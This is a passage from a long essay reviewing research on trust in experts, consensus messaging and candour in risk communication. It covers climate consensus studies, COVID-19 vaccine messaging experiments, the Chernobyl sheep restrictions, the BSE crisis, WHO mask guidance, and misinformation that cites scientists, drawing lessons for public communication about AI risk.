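Now imagine 200 such cases. The claim is true in 100 of them, and there the honest and herding groups each agree in 45 of their 50 cases. The claim is false in the other 100, where the honest groups agree in 5 of their 50 cases and the herding groups in 45 of theirs. The experts therefore agree in 140 cases. The claim is true in 90 of those, so hearing that the experts agree should raise the listener's belief in it from 50% to 64%. But the experts are herding in 90 of the 140 (45 where the claim is true and 45 where it is false),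 so the listener's suspicion of herding should also rise from 50% to 64%.

| Suspicion of herding before the message | Belief in the claim after it | Suspicion of herding after it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83% | 17% |
| 50% | 64% | 64% |
| 90% | 52% | 94% |

All three listeners started with the same view of the claim, heard the same true statement and reasoned correctly. The most suspicious one learned almost nothing about the claim and became more certain that the experts were following one another. In this example, that result follows from what the listener already thought of the experts, though an observer might call it motivated reasoning.

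Repeating the message won't help that listener, because experts who merely follow one another would also keep agreeing. Evidence that the experts think independently would help. It could include cases where they disagreed with each other or changed their minds when new data came in. The lower agreement among climate experts on whether to speak of a crisis, 88%, is a small example, since experts following one another would have less reason to disagree. Reducing suspicion from 50% to 10% before the message adds 19 points to the final belief, more than the 14 points the agreement itself gave the middle listener.

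Real listeners seem to reason somewhat like this. Orchinik and colleagues asked 847 Americans what they would believe if 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists agreed. For each additional percentage point of agreement, belief in human-caused climate change rose by 0.24 points on average, ratings of the agreeing scientists' skill by 0.15, and ratings of their bias by 0.11. Changes in people's views of the scientists, especially of their skill, were better predictors of who would be persuaded than age, party or education.

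Belief fell for 54% of participants when agreement rose from 97% to 99%, as if they found near-unanimity suspicious. Some of this is probably noise, because people don't place a slider precisely, and 42% also lowered their belief when agreement rose from 50% to 75%. How much of the message's effect depends on people's view of the scientists is also uncertain, with estimates of 45% in the main sample and 40% and 9% in two others. These estimates share the weakness Kahan found in the gateway model, since nobody randomly assigned people to think well or badly of scientists.

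Orchinik and colleagues partly fixed this by giving two other groups a short text before the questions. One text described the long history and foundations of climate science. It raised ratings of the agreeing scientists' skill by about 2 points out of 100 and belief in climate change by 2.4 points, on top of the effect of the consensus. The other text described how scientific institutions limit bias. It probably raised ratings of skill too, but neither text reduced perceived bias much.

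That is discouraging for AI because the public doubts AI scientists' trustworthiness more than their competence. A paragraph may be enough to make experts seem more skilled, but people who suspect their motives will probably want more than an assurance that safeguards exist.

### Twenty ways to raise trust in climate scientists

*Preregistration* (2026) describes a megastudy, registered in April of that year, that should show which kinds of information help. The researchers chose 20 short interventions from more than 100 proposals and will test them on Americans, with a control group that reads about neckties, baseball or dancing. Participants will rate climate scientists' competence, integrity, benevolence and openness. A week later, the researchers will resurvey the control group and the people who saw the five most effective interventions. The researchers do not appear to have published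 any results as of early December 2026.

Several of the texts explain how scientists measure and model the climate and review each other's work. One is an edited news article reporting that old climate models, despite some flaws, predicted global warming remarkably well. Another says that insurers and other large companies rely on climate projections. The study also includes a consensus message, so it will allow a direct comparison between telling people that scientists agree and showing them why that agreement might be trustworthy.

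Of these interventions, the article about old models is the most promising basis for warranted trust, because the models made predictions that could have failed and readers can compare them with the temperatures that followed. Companies' reliance on climate projections is also useful evidence, because an insurer that uses bad projections loses money. The quiz "Which Type of Climate Scientist Are You?" is designed to make participants feel that they share scientists' values. It may well raise trust, but a similar quiz could also raise trust in people whose predictions are unreliable, such as astrologers.

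Because the study does not include unreliable scientists for comparison, it cannot show whether an intervention helps people to trust the right ones.

### What a consensus message requires

Before communicators can say that experts agree, someone has to have measured the agreement. The 97% figure for climate change is strong partly because researchers reached similar numbers in different ways, by surveying climate scientists and by reviewing their papers. *Our new research is published* (Cook, BaerbelW and colleagues, 2026) summarises the best-known review, from 2013, as finding that 97% of relevant climate papers agreed that humans were causing global warming. That percentage covers only the abstracts that took a position on the cause, and about two-thirds of the nearly 12,000 in the review took none. A reasonable explanation is that scientists seldom restate what their colleagues take for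 granted, but communicators should know what the figure covers before using it.

The message must also claim agreement only on what the experts were asked. Experts who agree that humans are warming the planet may disagree about whether a carbon tax is the best response, and climate scientists have no special authority on how much people should pay to protect later generations.

Finally, the experts must have been able to reach a different conclusion. Climate scientists work in many countries, for employers with different interests, and use separate sources of evidence such as ice cores, satellites and ocean measurements. A hundred employees of one AI company may sincerely agree about a danger, but they share an employer and have seen the same internal results, so their agreement might be little stronger evidence than the word of a few of them. Listeners may already take this into account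 to some extent. In four studies of environmental, health and technology crises, with about 55,000 participants, scientists and public consensus persuaded Americans more than government and industry leaders did, according to Boston College's *Mobilizing action* (2026).

AI researchers disagree about the chance of a catastrophe, so an honest consensus message would have to be about a narrower claim on which someone has measured agreement. An open letter with a thousand signatures doesn't measure agreement, because it doesn't show how many people read it and declined to sign.

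## What has vaccine communication shown about candour?

Anyone writing honestly about AI risk has to admit what is uncertain and what counts against their claim, and may worry that this will reduce support. Health officials had a similar worry about COVID-19 vaccines, which protected people well but had side effects, a few of them dangerous. Researchers therefore ran experiments on what happens when officials are open about drawbacks.

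The answer depends on which outcome the researchers measured. A message can affect what people know about a vaccine, how much they trust health authorities, whether they intend to get vaccinated, and whether they do. These outcomes often change separately and sometimes in opposite directions.

### Vague reassurance and open statements

In 2021, Petersen, Bor and colleagues compared ways of describing a vaccine to more than 13,000 people, half of them American and half Danish (*Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance*). The vaccine was hypothetical, because changing the details of a real one would be unethical. Some participants read specific facts about it, which could be good, neutral or bad (such as being less effective or less safe than a flu vaccine). Others read vague reassurance, such as that the vaccine was "sufficiently effective"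 or its side effects were "acceptable" (examples from Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns, *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*).

Stedtnitz and colleagues report that openness about a vaccine's bad features made people less willing to have it, but vague reassurance reduced willingness almost as much. An official who chose vague reassurance to protect uptake would therefore have gained very little. Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* reports that open statements of good or neutral facts increased acceptance.

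People trusted the health authorities more after reading open statements about a vaccine, even about its drawbacks, and less after reading vague ones. Vague reassurance also encouraged belief in conspiracy theories, while openness helped prevent it. Petersen's explanation is that evasive answers make people suspect someone is misleading them.

He also argues that people who hesitate because of a known side effect have a reason for hesitating, so officials can still explain why the vaccine may be worth having. This is plausible, but an experiment with a hypothetical vaccine cannot show how many of these people would eventually get a real one.

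### How sceptics respond to a balanced message

In April 2021, Kerr and colleagues gave 1,959 unvaccinated British adults under 50 one of two texts. The persuasive text was a shortened page from the National Health Service website. It called the vaccines "safe and effective" and listed minor side effects without giving their frequency. The balanced text presented vaccination as the reader's own choice. It gave case numbers and side-effect rates from a typical trial, said that nobody knew how long immunity would last, and corrected some common misunderstandings.

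On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the balanced text 5.39 for trustworthiness and the persuasive text 5.28. Neither this difference nor the difference in their intentions to have the vaccine was significant. But most participants already thought well of the vaccines, so we can learn little about sceptics from the averages. Participants who began with doubts found the balanced text and its producers more trustworthy. They also felt less angry while reading it and mentally argued against it less. Only the keenest 14% found the persuasive text slightly more trustworthy.

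The experiment on nuclear power, in which the persuasive text produced more support but less trust, had a more even mix of supporters and opponents. Sceptics again trusted the balanced text more. But the persuasive text's advantage in support did not depend on people's starting views, so sceptics' lower trust in it does not seem to have made them resist it. Kerr and colleagues had not asked about support for the plant beforehand, so they could not tell whether the persuasive text had raised support or the balanced one had lowered it.

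### What happens when the news gets worse

Candour may also help later, if the first estimate proves too optimistic. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, asked 328 British adults to imagine a government representative announcing a vaccine. One group read that the vaccine was 60% effective. The other read that it was 50% to 70% effective, that the data did not allow a more precise estimate, and that some things might still be unknown.

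At first the two groups trusted the representative equally and were equally likely to want the vaccine, so admitting uncertainty did not measurably reduce either. Everyone then read that the most reliable research put effectiveness closer to 40%. Both groups lost trust, but those who had heard the confident announcement lost more, with a difference of 0.34 standard deviations. Their intention to get vaccinated also fell further, although the gap between the groups' final intentions was too small to be statistically clear.

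The new figure fell outside the cautious representative's range, so admitting uncertainty seems to have helped even though the range was wrong. But the confident representative had also promised that the government would be able to lift restrictions, while the cautious one had only expressed hope that it would. Participants may have been reacting to the broken promise as much as to the lack of a range.

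Stedtnitz and colleagues avoided this problem by varying only whether people saw a range. In December 2020 they gave 2,165 British adults the same estimates of a hypothetical vaccine's safety or effectiveness, with or without a confidence interval (a range that allows for error in the data). The interval did not significantly reduce belief in the figures or willingness to have the vaccine. Participants then saw worse results that fell just inside the interval. Those who had seen the interval reacted less negatively, both in their view of the vaccine and in their willingness to have it.

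Together, these experiments suggest that giving a numerical range does little harm at first and reduces later disappointment. They don't show how long this benefit lasts in real life, where people hear from many sources and may forget that an official gave a range.

*The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of those, about 61% felt that key information was missing, and about 91% blamed communication they could not understand. People are not always right about why they hold a view, so this is weaker evidence than the experiments, but it suggests that a long list of caveats can also fail if nobody can follow it.

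### Overstating doubt

Candour requires admitting as much uncertainty as the evidence supports, and no more. Until 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, stated clearly on its website that there is no link between vaccines and autism. That year it changed the text to emphasise that a link could not be ruled out, although a large body of research had found none.

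The study *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines* (2026) divided 2,989 American adults into three groups, according to CIDRAP's *Words matter*. One group read the CDC's old wording, one read its new wording, and the third was a control. People who read the new wording thought vaccines were riskier, were less willing to have them, and trusted the CDC less, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026). They were also more open to conspiracy theories and to the selective use of research.

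Expressing doubt therefore does not automatically make an official seem more honest. The new wording also shows how someone can mislead people while sounding modest. Scientists can almost never rule something out completely, but a reader will reasonably assume that an agency would mention the possibility only if it had a good reason.

### From intentions to vaccinations

Most of these experiments measured intentions, which only roughly predict behaviour. Joi (2026), in *Major study suggests transparent communication is key to vaccine uptake*, describes research that followed 1.1 million people and found that many who were hesitant during the pandemic later got vaccinated as evidence about safety and effectiveness became available.

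Even parents' intentions to vaccinate can be hard to change. In *Effective Messages in Vaccine Promotion* (2014), Brendan Nyhan, Jason Reifler and colleagues tested four messages about the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine on 1,759 American parents. One corrected the claim that the vaccine causes autism, one described the dangers of the diseases, one showed photographs of sick children, and one was a mother's account of a baby who nearly died of measles. None of them made parents more likely to say they would vaccinate a future child.

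The correction reduced belief in a link between vaccines and autism, but it also reduced intention to vaccinate among the parents who liked vaccines least. Those parents may have accepted the fact and thought of other objections. Researchers have had trouble replicating backfire effects, so this result for one subgroup deserves some caution. The finding that the correction had no overall benefit is better evidence, although most American parents vaccinate their children anyway, so there was little room for improvement.

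Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues (2022), in *Communicating doctors’ consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations*, had more success with a different kind of fact, which was how widely doctors trusted the vaccines. They first surveyed 9,650 Czech doctors through the Czech Medical Chamber, to which every doctor in the country must belong. About 89% trusted the approved vaccines, and 90% had been vaccinated or intended to be. Members of the public most often guessed that only 50% of doctors trusted the vaccines.

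In March 2021 the researchers randomly chose half of a sample of 2,101 Czech adults and showed them charts of the doctors' answers. They then surveyed everyone about vaccination 11 more times until the end of November. From July, when any adult could easily get the vaccine, people who had seen the charts were about 4 percentage points more likely to have had at least one dose (3.5 or 4.4 points, depending on how the analysis adjusts for pre-existing differences). The gap remained stable through November. Since 70–75% of the control group had a dose by then, the charts reduced the number of unvaccinated people by roughly 13–16%.

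People reported their own vaccinations, but false answers do not seem to explain the result. When a different survey company later asked the same panel the same question, only two people who had reported a vaccination contradicted themselves, one in each group. The researchers also asked for details from official vaccination certificates, and people who had seen the charts were no less willing or able to provide them.

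It is less clear why the charts worked so well. Two weeks after people saw them, their estimates of how many doctors trusted the vaccines were only 5 points higher than the control group's, although the average guess had at first been 28 points too low. Perhaps a minority remembered the figure and acted on it. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence*, which reports research from December 2021, found that people who perceived more scientific consensus supported vaccination more, but found no evidence that the perception caused the support. By then the vaccines had been widely available for months in many countries, and people who were still unvaccinated may have been harder to persuade.

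The Czech charts openly reported doctors' doubts, though not the vaccine's drawbacks. They showed that 9% of doctors did not know whether to trust the vaccines and 2% did not trust them. The charts also gave people a good reason to believe the majority, because doctors were choosing the vaccine for themselves. About 88% of Czech doctors got vaccinated once the vaccine became available, though no law required them to.

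### Conversations with clinicians and chatbots

A clinician can ask what worries a patient, whereas the writer of a printed message has to guess. Motivational interviewing is a counselling style in which the clinician starts from the patient's concerns and avoids judging the patient. The clinician listens, repeats the concern back to check that they have understood it, asks permission before offering any information, and makes clear that the decision belongs to the patient. The aim is for people to find their own reasons to change. Clinicians have also used this approach to help patients stop smoking.

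*Pediatric Vaccine Hesitancy in the United States* calls motivational interviewing highly effective and cites work in Quebec, where counsellors spoke to hesitant parents in maternity wards soon after a birth. The pooled evidence is much less certain. *Addressing vaccine hesitancy* found only four randomised trials that compared motivational interviewing with usual care. People who received it were 7% more likely to get vaccinated, but the confidence interval ran from 22% less likely to 45% more likely. Across 55 trials, ordinary education raised the likelihood by 10%, with a much narrower interval of 3% to 16%.

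A much larger trial, *A Cluster Randomized Trial of a Vaccination Communication Educational Intervention* (Seal, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned ten US healthcare systems for military veterans either to offer staff training in the method or to carry on as usual. Over the following year, 38.9% of patients in the training group and 34.4% in the other group had a COVID-19 vaccine, but the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment for differences between the patients and the sites. The trial included 338,718 veterans, but with only ten sites it could still have missed a modest effect.

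The trial also tested the training rather than the conversations. Staff attended sessions that lasted between 10 minutes and two hours, and few came to the optional monthly practice. The trial therefore doesn't show what a skilled counsellor with enough time would achieve, but a health service that plans to train thousands of busy staff should not expect much. *Tailoring educational interventions targeting parental vaccine hesitancy* describes another trial, in which training physicians to ask about mothers' concerns, acknowledge them and then give advice had no effect on the mothers' hesitancy after six months.

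Chatbots can spend more time with people than clinicians can. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested one in China with 2,671 parents of girls aged about 12 to 15. Human papillomavirus (HPV) causes almost all cervical cancer, and most Chinese families have to pay for the vaccine. The researchers randomly assigned whole school classes rather than individual parents, and measured the results after two weeks.

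| Outcome | Chatbot | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Score for knowledge and spotting rumours, out of 10 | 6.3 before, 7.1 after | 6.1 before, 6.2 after |
| Parents with high confidence in the vaccine | 61.4% before, 66.5% after | 57.8% before, 60.3% after |
| Parents willing to vaccinate their daughter | 74.3% before, 70.9% after | 72.1% before, 68.1% after |
| Parents who consulted a health professional about it | 49.1% | 17.6% |
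| Daughters with an appointment | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| Daughters who had the vaccine | 1.3% | 0.1% |

The chatbot improved knowledge and led many more parents to consult a professional and book an appointment, but it made no significant difference to willingness or confidence. It probably helped already willing parents take the next step. The headline result, 7.1% against 1.8%, consists mostly of appointments, and two weeks is too short to know how many families kept them. Only 17 girls in the chatbot group and one in the other group had received the vaccine.

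Nearly 89% of the parents who used the chatbot asked about safety or side effects, so a leaflet that leaves out drawbacks probably omits what most readers want to know.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

People who speak publicly about AI face the same trade-off between agreement now and trust later. A company that calls its safeguards "robust" without giving test results offers much the same vague reassurance as "acceptable side effects". A campaigner who gives a single date for when AI will reach a dangerous level of capability may get more attention than one who gives a range, but will probably lose more trust if the date passes uneventfully.

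The comparison between vaccines and AI is much weaker for catastrophic risks. A vaccine leaflet can state how many people in a trial fell ill with and without the vaccine. Nobody can run such a trial for human extinction, so a range for its probability describes people's judgements rather than measurement error. Stedtnitz and colleagues note that the public reacts worst to uncertainty caused by expert disagreement, which is a large part of the uncertainty about AI.

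Vaccination is also partly a personal choice. *Effect of Information about COVID-19 Vaccine Effectiveness and Side Effects* notes that it is an invasive procedure with well-defined risks to the individual, and that some countries require informed consent. A person who learns about a side effect can decline the injection, but nobody can opt out of an AI catastrophe. Society has to decide together how much risk to accept, so the closest of these experiments is the one on nuclear power, where the balanced text was associated with lower support. Candour about AI may reduce political support in a similar way.

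Health officials were trying to reassure people, so candour meant admitting dangers. Someone who warns of an AI catastrophe would have to admit reasons to think it will not happen. Kerr and colleagues tested only texts in favour of vaccines and nuclear power, and called for research on messages that try to dissuade people. So their findings are better evidence of how an AI company should describe its products than of how its critics should describe the danger.

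## What goes wrong when trust rests on authority alone?

A minister who says only that scientists consider beef safe is asking the public to rely on the scientists' standing, without giving the kind of evidence found in a vaccine leaflet that lists the rates of side effects. That often works well enough, because the scientists are often right. But when they are wrong, or when someone merely looks like a scientist, people with no other information may not find out until they have been harmed.

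### Sheep farming after Chernobyl

In May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding* draws on long interviews with sheep farmers there. Scientists and politicians at first dismissed the effects as negligible. On 20 June the government suddenly banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas, and scientists confidently predicted that the ban would last about three weeks. Farmers could manage a ban of that length, since few lambs would be ready to sell before late August. But after three weeks, the government extended the ban indefinitely.

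The scientists' model was based on alkaline clay, which binds caesium so that plants cannot take it up. On clay, the sheep would have eaten contaminated grass once and the problem would then have faded. But the Cumbrian hills are acid peat, in which caesium stays mobile, so it kept passing from the soil through the grass into the lambs. Scientists had studied peat before, but only for physical properties such as erosion, and the mistake became clear only over the next two years. Griffiths (2012), then the Welsh health minister, reported that the restrictions originally covered 9,800 UK farms and more than four million sheep. According to the Food Standards Agency's *Post-Chernobyl monitoring and controls survey reports*, the last restrictions ended on 1 June 2012, almost 26 years after the three-week prediction.

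The farmers spotted other errors, though they could hardly have spotted the one about soil chemistry. When scientists spread a mineral called bentonite on the hillside to test whether it would bind the caesium, they fenced sheep into the test plots. Farmers told them that sheep used to open hills would lose condition behind fences and ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them and later quietly abandoned the experiment for that reason. Scientists also advised farmers to keep lambs longer on the cleaner valley pastures, where, as one farmer explained, the scarce grass would be "reduced to a desert in days". Some farmers who kept their sheep as advised lost their compensation because they had not sold within the set period.

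The experts did not catch these errors because they did not think they could learn anything from the people they were advising. AI developers could make a similar mistake if they assume a model will behave in a hospital or call centre as it did in their tests, and do not ask the people who work there.

The farmers also doubted where the caesium came from. The worst contamination lay in a crescent near Sellafield, a nuclear complex where a reactor had caught fire in 1957, when the site was called Windscale. The authorities had kept much about that fire secret. Scientists insisted that Sellafield was not to blame this time, citing the ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134 in the samples. Caesium-134 decays much faster than caesium-137, so old fallout contains relatively little of it. The ratio should be about ten to one in material from Sellafield and about two to one in fresh fallout from Chernobyl,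 and the scientists said the samples matched Chernobyl.

When Wynne's team asked sceptical farmers why they did not accept this, many talked about the 1957 fire. The interviewers first thought the farmers had not answered the question. But the farmers could not check an isotope ratio, and they knew how the authorities had treated them the last time. They also asked the agriculture ministry for caesium measurements taken on the hilltops before Chernobyl, which would have been a good test of its claim. The ministry first referred them to a document that contained only later data, and then to earlier figures from the lowland coast. Scientists eventually admitted that only about half of the caesium came from Chernobyl. The rest came from sources including nuclear weapons tests and the 1957 fire.

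The farmers weren't necessarily right about everything. Some accused the scientists of hiding what they knew, while others accused them of not knowing much, and Wynne acknowledges that these charges contradict each other. The interviews cannot show how common each view was. Wynne thinks the farmers were defending their identity as specialists against outsiders who ignored their skills, though a reviewer in Times Higher Education's *Woolly thinking in the field* was sceptical of that interpretation. Their loss of trust can be explained without it, because two confident predictions had failed within weeks and nobody had admitted a mistake.

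### Reassurance about British beef

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease", is a fatal brain disease that vets identified in British cattle in 1986. Scientists hoped it would behave like scrapie, a similar sheep disease that people had lived alongside for more than two centuries without apparent harm. In 1989 a group of experts led by the zoologist Richard Southwood judged the risk to humans remote, but warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if they were wrong. The government then banned the cattle organs most likely to carry the infection from human food.

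In May 1990 vets reported a BSE-like disease in a pet cat, which suggested that BSE might spread between species in ways scrapie had not. That month the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras, and the government's chief medical officer said everyone could eat beef safely.

Lord Phillips, a senior judge, later led a public inquiry into the crisis. The BSE Inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000) found that the government had not concealed the growing evidence against the comparison with scrapie. But the government had not told the public that scientists now thought BSE more likely to infect humans, and it kept saying that beef was safe. Some of these statements did not mention that safety depended on slaughterhouses removing the dangerous organs. Inspectors later found that slaughterhouses did not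 always do so.

On 20 March 1996, the government announced that ten people had developed a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, and that BSE was the most likely cause. The new form has since killed almost 180 people in Britain. The inquiry concluded that ministers had not lied. They believed the risk was remote and feared causing a panic, but their campaign of reassurance was a mistake, and the public felt betrayed after the announcement.

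Southwood's group gave a provisional opinion and said how bad it would be if they were wrong. When that opinion reached the public, it had become a plain statement that beef was safe. Eating a burger was good evidence that Gummer believed this, but he was no better placed than other politicians to know whether it was true. The Czech doctors who reported getting vaccinated gave more informative evidence, because they were acting on their professional knowledge.

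The public could not easily judge the agriculture ministry's motives either. The ministry was responsible for both the farming industry and food safety, so shoppers could not tell whether concern for beef sales had influenced its advice. Parliament later gave food safety to a separate body, the Food Standards Agency. Insiders at AI companies have a similar problem, since some listeners suspect that even sincere warnings are marketing. Because listeners cannot see sincerity, a sincere speaker gains from letting someone else examine the conflict of interest.

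### Changing advice on masks

The World Health Organization (WHO) issued its first guidance on masks for the new coronavirus, *Advice on the use of masks the community, during home care*, on 29 January 2020. WHO told people without symptoms that they did not need a medical mask, because no evidence was available that one would protect them. It also promised to revise the guidance as more data arrived.

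WHO repeated that promise on 6 April in its *Advice on the use of masks in the context of COVID-19* (2020), but still did not recommend masks for the general public. According to The Independent's *Coronavirus*, WHO warned that wide use of masks "carries uncertainties and critical risks", including self-contamination and shortages of medical supplies. On 5 June, WHO advised governments to encourage the public to wear masks in some situations, such as on crowded public transport, and gave advice on fabric and the number of layers. WHO's *Mask use in the context of COVID-19* (2020) updated the guidance again on 1 December.

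This looked like a reversal to anyone who had taken the earlier advice to mean "masks don't work", but the direct evidence had changed less than the advice. In June, WHO still had no high-quality studies showing that masks protected healthy people in everyday life. It did have more evidence that infected people could spread the virus before they felt ill, so a person who seemed healthy might protect others by wearing a mask.

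Some of the confusion came from the phrase "no evidence". In January it meant that researchers had not properly tested masks against this virus in everyday life, but people could easily take it to mean that researchers had tested masks and found them useless.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, officials advised the public against buying masks because they were unsure whether masks worked and feared that hospitals would run out. On 29 February 2020, the US surgeon general, Jerome Adams, told Americans on Twitter to stop buying them. He said that masks were not effective for the general public, but also that healthcare workers would be at risk without them. Both statements could be true, since a nurse who treats infected patients faces a different danger from a shopper, but Adams did not explain this. In early April, the US government began recommending cloth face coverings.

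WHO was more open than Adams. It listed shortages among its reasons and, according to The Independent, urged governments considering masks to explain their reasons to the public. Its promise to revise the guidance was also candid but rather vague, because WHO did not say what kind of data would change the advice. WHO could have said in January that it advised against masks for healthy people because supplies were short and because it thought people without symptoms seldom spread the virus. When that assumption proved doubtful, readers would have expected the advice to change. Readers who know only the conclusion cannot tell whether new advice is a minor correction or a sign that the experts never knew what they were talking about.

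These documents show what officials advised, but not how much the change reduced trust. The vaccine experiment by Batteux and colleagues is better evidence on that point. In it, the confident announcement reduced trust more than the cautious one did.

If a researcher moves a forecast about AI from 2028 to 2032, the change may reflect a year of slow progress on one kind of test, or it may mean that the whole argument has failed. The public can tell which only if the researcher explained at the start what the date depended on.

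### False claims that look scientific

The experts in Cumbria and the BSE crisis were real, but trust in authority can also benefit people who only sound like experts. In *Misplaced trust*, O'Brien, Palmer and Albarracin (2021) tested this in four experiments with Americans recruited online.

In the first two experiments, participants read that the US government had created the fictional "Valza virus" in a laboratory and covered it up. Half read a version that cited scientists at prominent universities and described their studies, while the other half read one that cited activists. The third experiment used a false claim from real websites, that genetically modified food causes tumours. Participants then rated how credible the article was, on a scale of 1 to 5, and answered questions about their trust in science.

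| Experiment | High trust, scientists cited | High trust, activists cited | Low trust, scientists cited | Low trust, activists cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: virus (532 people) | 3.77 | 2.90 | 3.82 | 3.90 |
| 2: virus (472 people) | 3.48 | 2.83 | 3.55 | 3.32 |
| 3: modified food (605 people) | 3.59 | 2.98 | 3.96 | 3.77 |

People with high trust in science (one standard deviation above average) believed the false article considerably more when it cited scientists. For people with low trust (one standard deviation below average), the difference was not statistically significant in any of the three experiments. In the third, the researchers also asked participants whether to send the article to students in an online class. The estimated probability that a high-trust reader would vote to send it was 78% when it cited scientists and 49% when it did not.

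In all three experiments in the table, people with low trust in science believed the false article at least as much as people with high trust, whichever version they read. This is evidence against the idea that trusting science makes people gullible. Warren, the editor of the British Psychological Society's *Research Digest*, took it as a sign that trust in science still has some benefit. Trust seems to have protected people from the activists' version, and mentioning scientists seems to have removed most of that protection. O'Brien and his co-authors told The Journalist's Resource that they do not consider trust in science risky in itself. They worry that broad trust leaves people open to claims that only look scientific.

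The researchers assigned the articles at random, but they could only measure trust rather than assign it, and they did so after people had read the article, which may have affected the answers. They also gave participants a short test on scientific method. One question asked what would best show that a moving dumbbell builds strength, and the correct answer was a comparison with people who used ordinary dumbbells. In all three experiments, people who scored higher believed the false articles less.

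Even this skill had a limit. One version of the food article described a real experiment on tumour growth in laboratory animals but didn't mention that the journal that published it had later retracted it. Mentioning the science increased belief more among people who did well on the test, apparently because they recognised a peer-reviewed experiment. They knew what good evidence looks like, but they also needed someone to tell them about the retraction.

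The fourth experiment tested whether a short prompt could help. Before reading about modified food, some participants gave three examples of people needing to think for themselves and not "blindly trust" what they were told. Others gave three examples of science benefiting humanity, and a control group described three interesting landscapes. Among the 382 of 613 participants who passed an attention check, belief averaged 3.23 after the prompt to think critically, 3.40 after the prompt about science's benefits and 3.54 in the control group.

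The critical prompt clearly beat the control, by about 0.3 points. It may also have beaten the prompt about science, but that difference was significant only when O'Brien and colleagues included people who had failed the attention check. A bigger problem is that every article in these experiments was false, so a prompt that made people doubt everything would have looked just as successful.

### The case for trusting scientists

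People who trust scientists generally have more accurate beliefs about scientific questions. Drummond and Fischhoff found this in their American surveys. In *Susceptibility to misinformation about COVID-19 around the world* (2020), which covered five countries, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues found that people with more trust in scientists were less likely to believe false claims about the virus. These are correlations, and people may trust scientists partly because they already agree with them. Still, trusting the people who study a subject probably does usually help.

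The general crisis of trust is also less severe than many people suppose. In the 68-country survey by Cologna and colleagues, scientists' average score for trustworthiness was 3.62 out of 5, which the researchers call moderately high, and no country's average fell below the midpoint of the scale. This suggests that most people are willing to listen to scientists, but it doesn't show that the trust is deserved or help anyone decide which scientist to believe when two of them disagree.

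A person with no time to check anything would therefore do better to trust scientists than to distrust them. The farmers, the shoppers and the readers of the false articles went wrong because they had nothing else to rely on when their trust was misplaced, not because they trusted someone.

### Whether trust is easier to lose than to gain

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993) that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. He asked 103 students to imagine 45 news events about a nuclear power plant in their community, some good and some bad, and to rate how strongly each would affect their trust in the plant's managers. The bad news generally had a much larger effect. Slovic thought this was partly because accidents and lies are visible events, whereas running a plant safely mostly means that nothing happens.

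The students were only predicting their own reactions, and it is hard to choose good and bad events of equal size. A serious accident is much bigger news than a training programme, so it should probably change people's minds more. Mathew White and Richard Eiser tested part of this objection in 2005 and found that the imbalance depended on how specific the information was and how dangerous the hazard seemed.

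People's prior beliefs also affect how they respond to news about a hazard. In 2004, Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon reported a survey of 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Bad news again affected trust more than good news did, but the effect varied with people's existing views of the technology. George Cvetkovich and colleagues had found in 2002 that people who already trusted the managers of a hazard interpreted new information about them more favourably, so trust can survive some bad news.

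Some losses of trust that look sudden may have happened slowly. The Cumbrian farmers had rarely objected to Sellafield in public before 1986, and then seemed to turn against the authorities within months. Wynne found that many had doubted the authorities for years but kept quiet, partly because relatives and neighbours worked at the plant. A survey in 1985 might have missed these doubts and overstated how much the farmers trusted the authorities.

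People can also forgive a lapse more easily than a lie. *Promises and lies* (2006), by Maurice Schweitzer, John Hershey and Eric Bradlow, reports on a game in which players could entrust money to a partner. When the partner kept the money, players lost trust but regained it after the partner behaved well for several rounds. When the partner had also deceived them, trust never fully recovered, even after an apology. A game with small sums is very different from a food scandal, but the result suggests that experts who admit an error early have a fair chance of regaining trust.

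The evidence therefore supports a weaker version of Slovic's claim. Bad news often counts for more than good news, but how much more depends on the hazard, the kind of news and the audience. In his study, the only good-news event that substantially raised the students' trust was the creation of a board of local citizens and environmentalists with the legal power to shut the plant down.

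## How can a non-specialist tell which experts to believe?

Hardwig advised outsiders to suspend belief, if possible, when experts contradict each other, but a juror has to reach a verdict and a voter has to choose a candidate. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) thought people in this position can sometimes have good reasons to prefer one expert without becoming experts themselves. They can do this by looking for evidence about the experts instead of the claim.

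### Five kinds of evidence about experts

Goldman listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the experts' competence, their interests and biases, and their track records.

An outsider watching two experts argue usually cannot tell whether the technical premises are true or how well they support the conclusion, but may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman thought this was some evidence that the first expert knew more. However, a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can give the same impression, and most people see only a few sentences of the exchange in the news.

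Agreement from other experts seems more solid, but it depends on whether they reached their opinions independently.

Appraisals include degrees, licences and professional reputations. They are easy to look up, but they are another form of agreement, because an institution awards a degree to people who have learned what it considers true and important. If the whole field is mistaken, its credentials mean little. Goldman cited a book in which the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that the mental health professions had many credentials but much less proven expertise.

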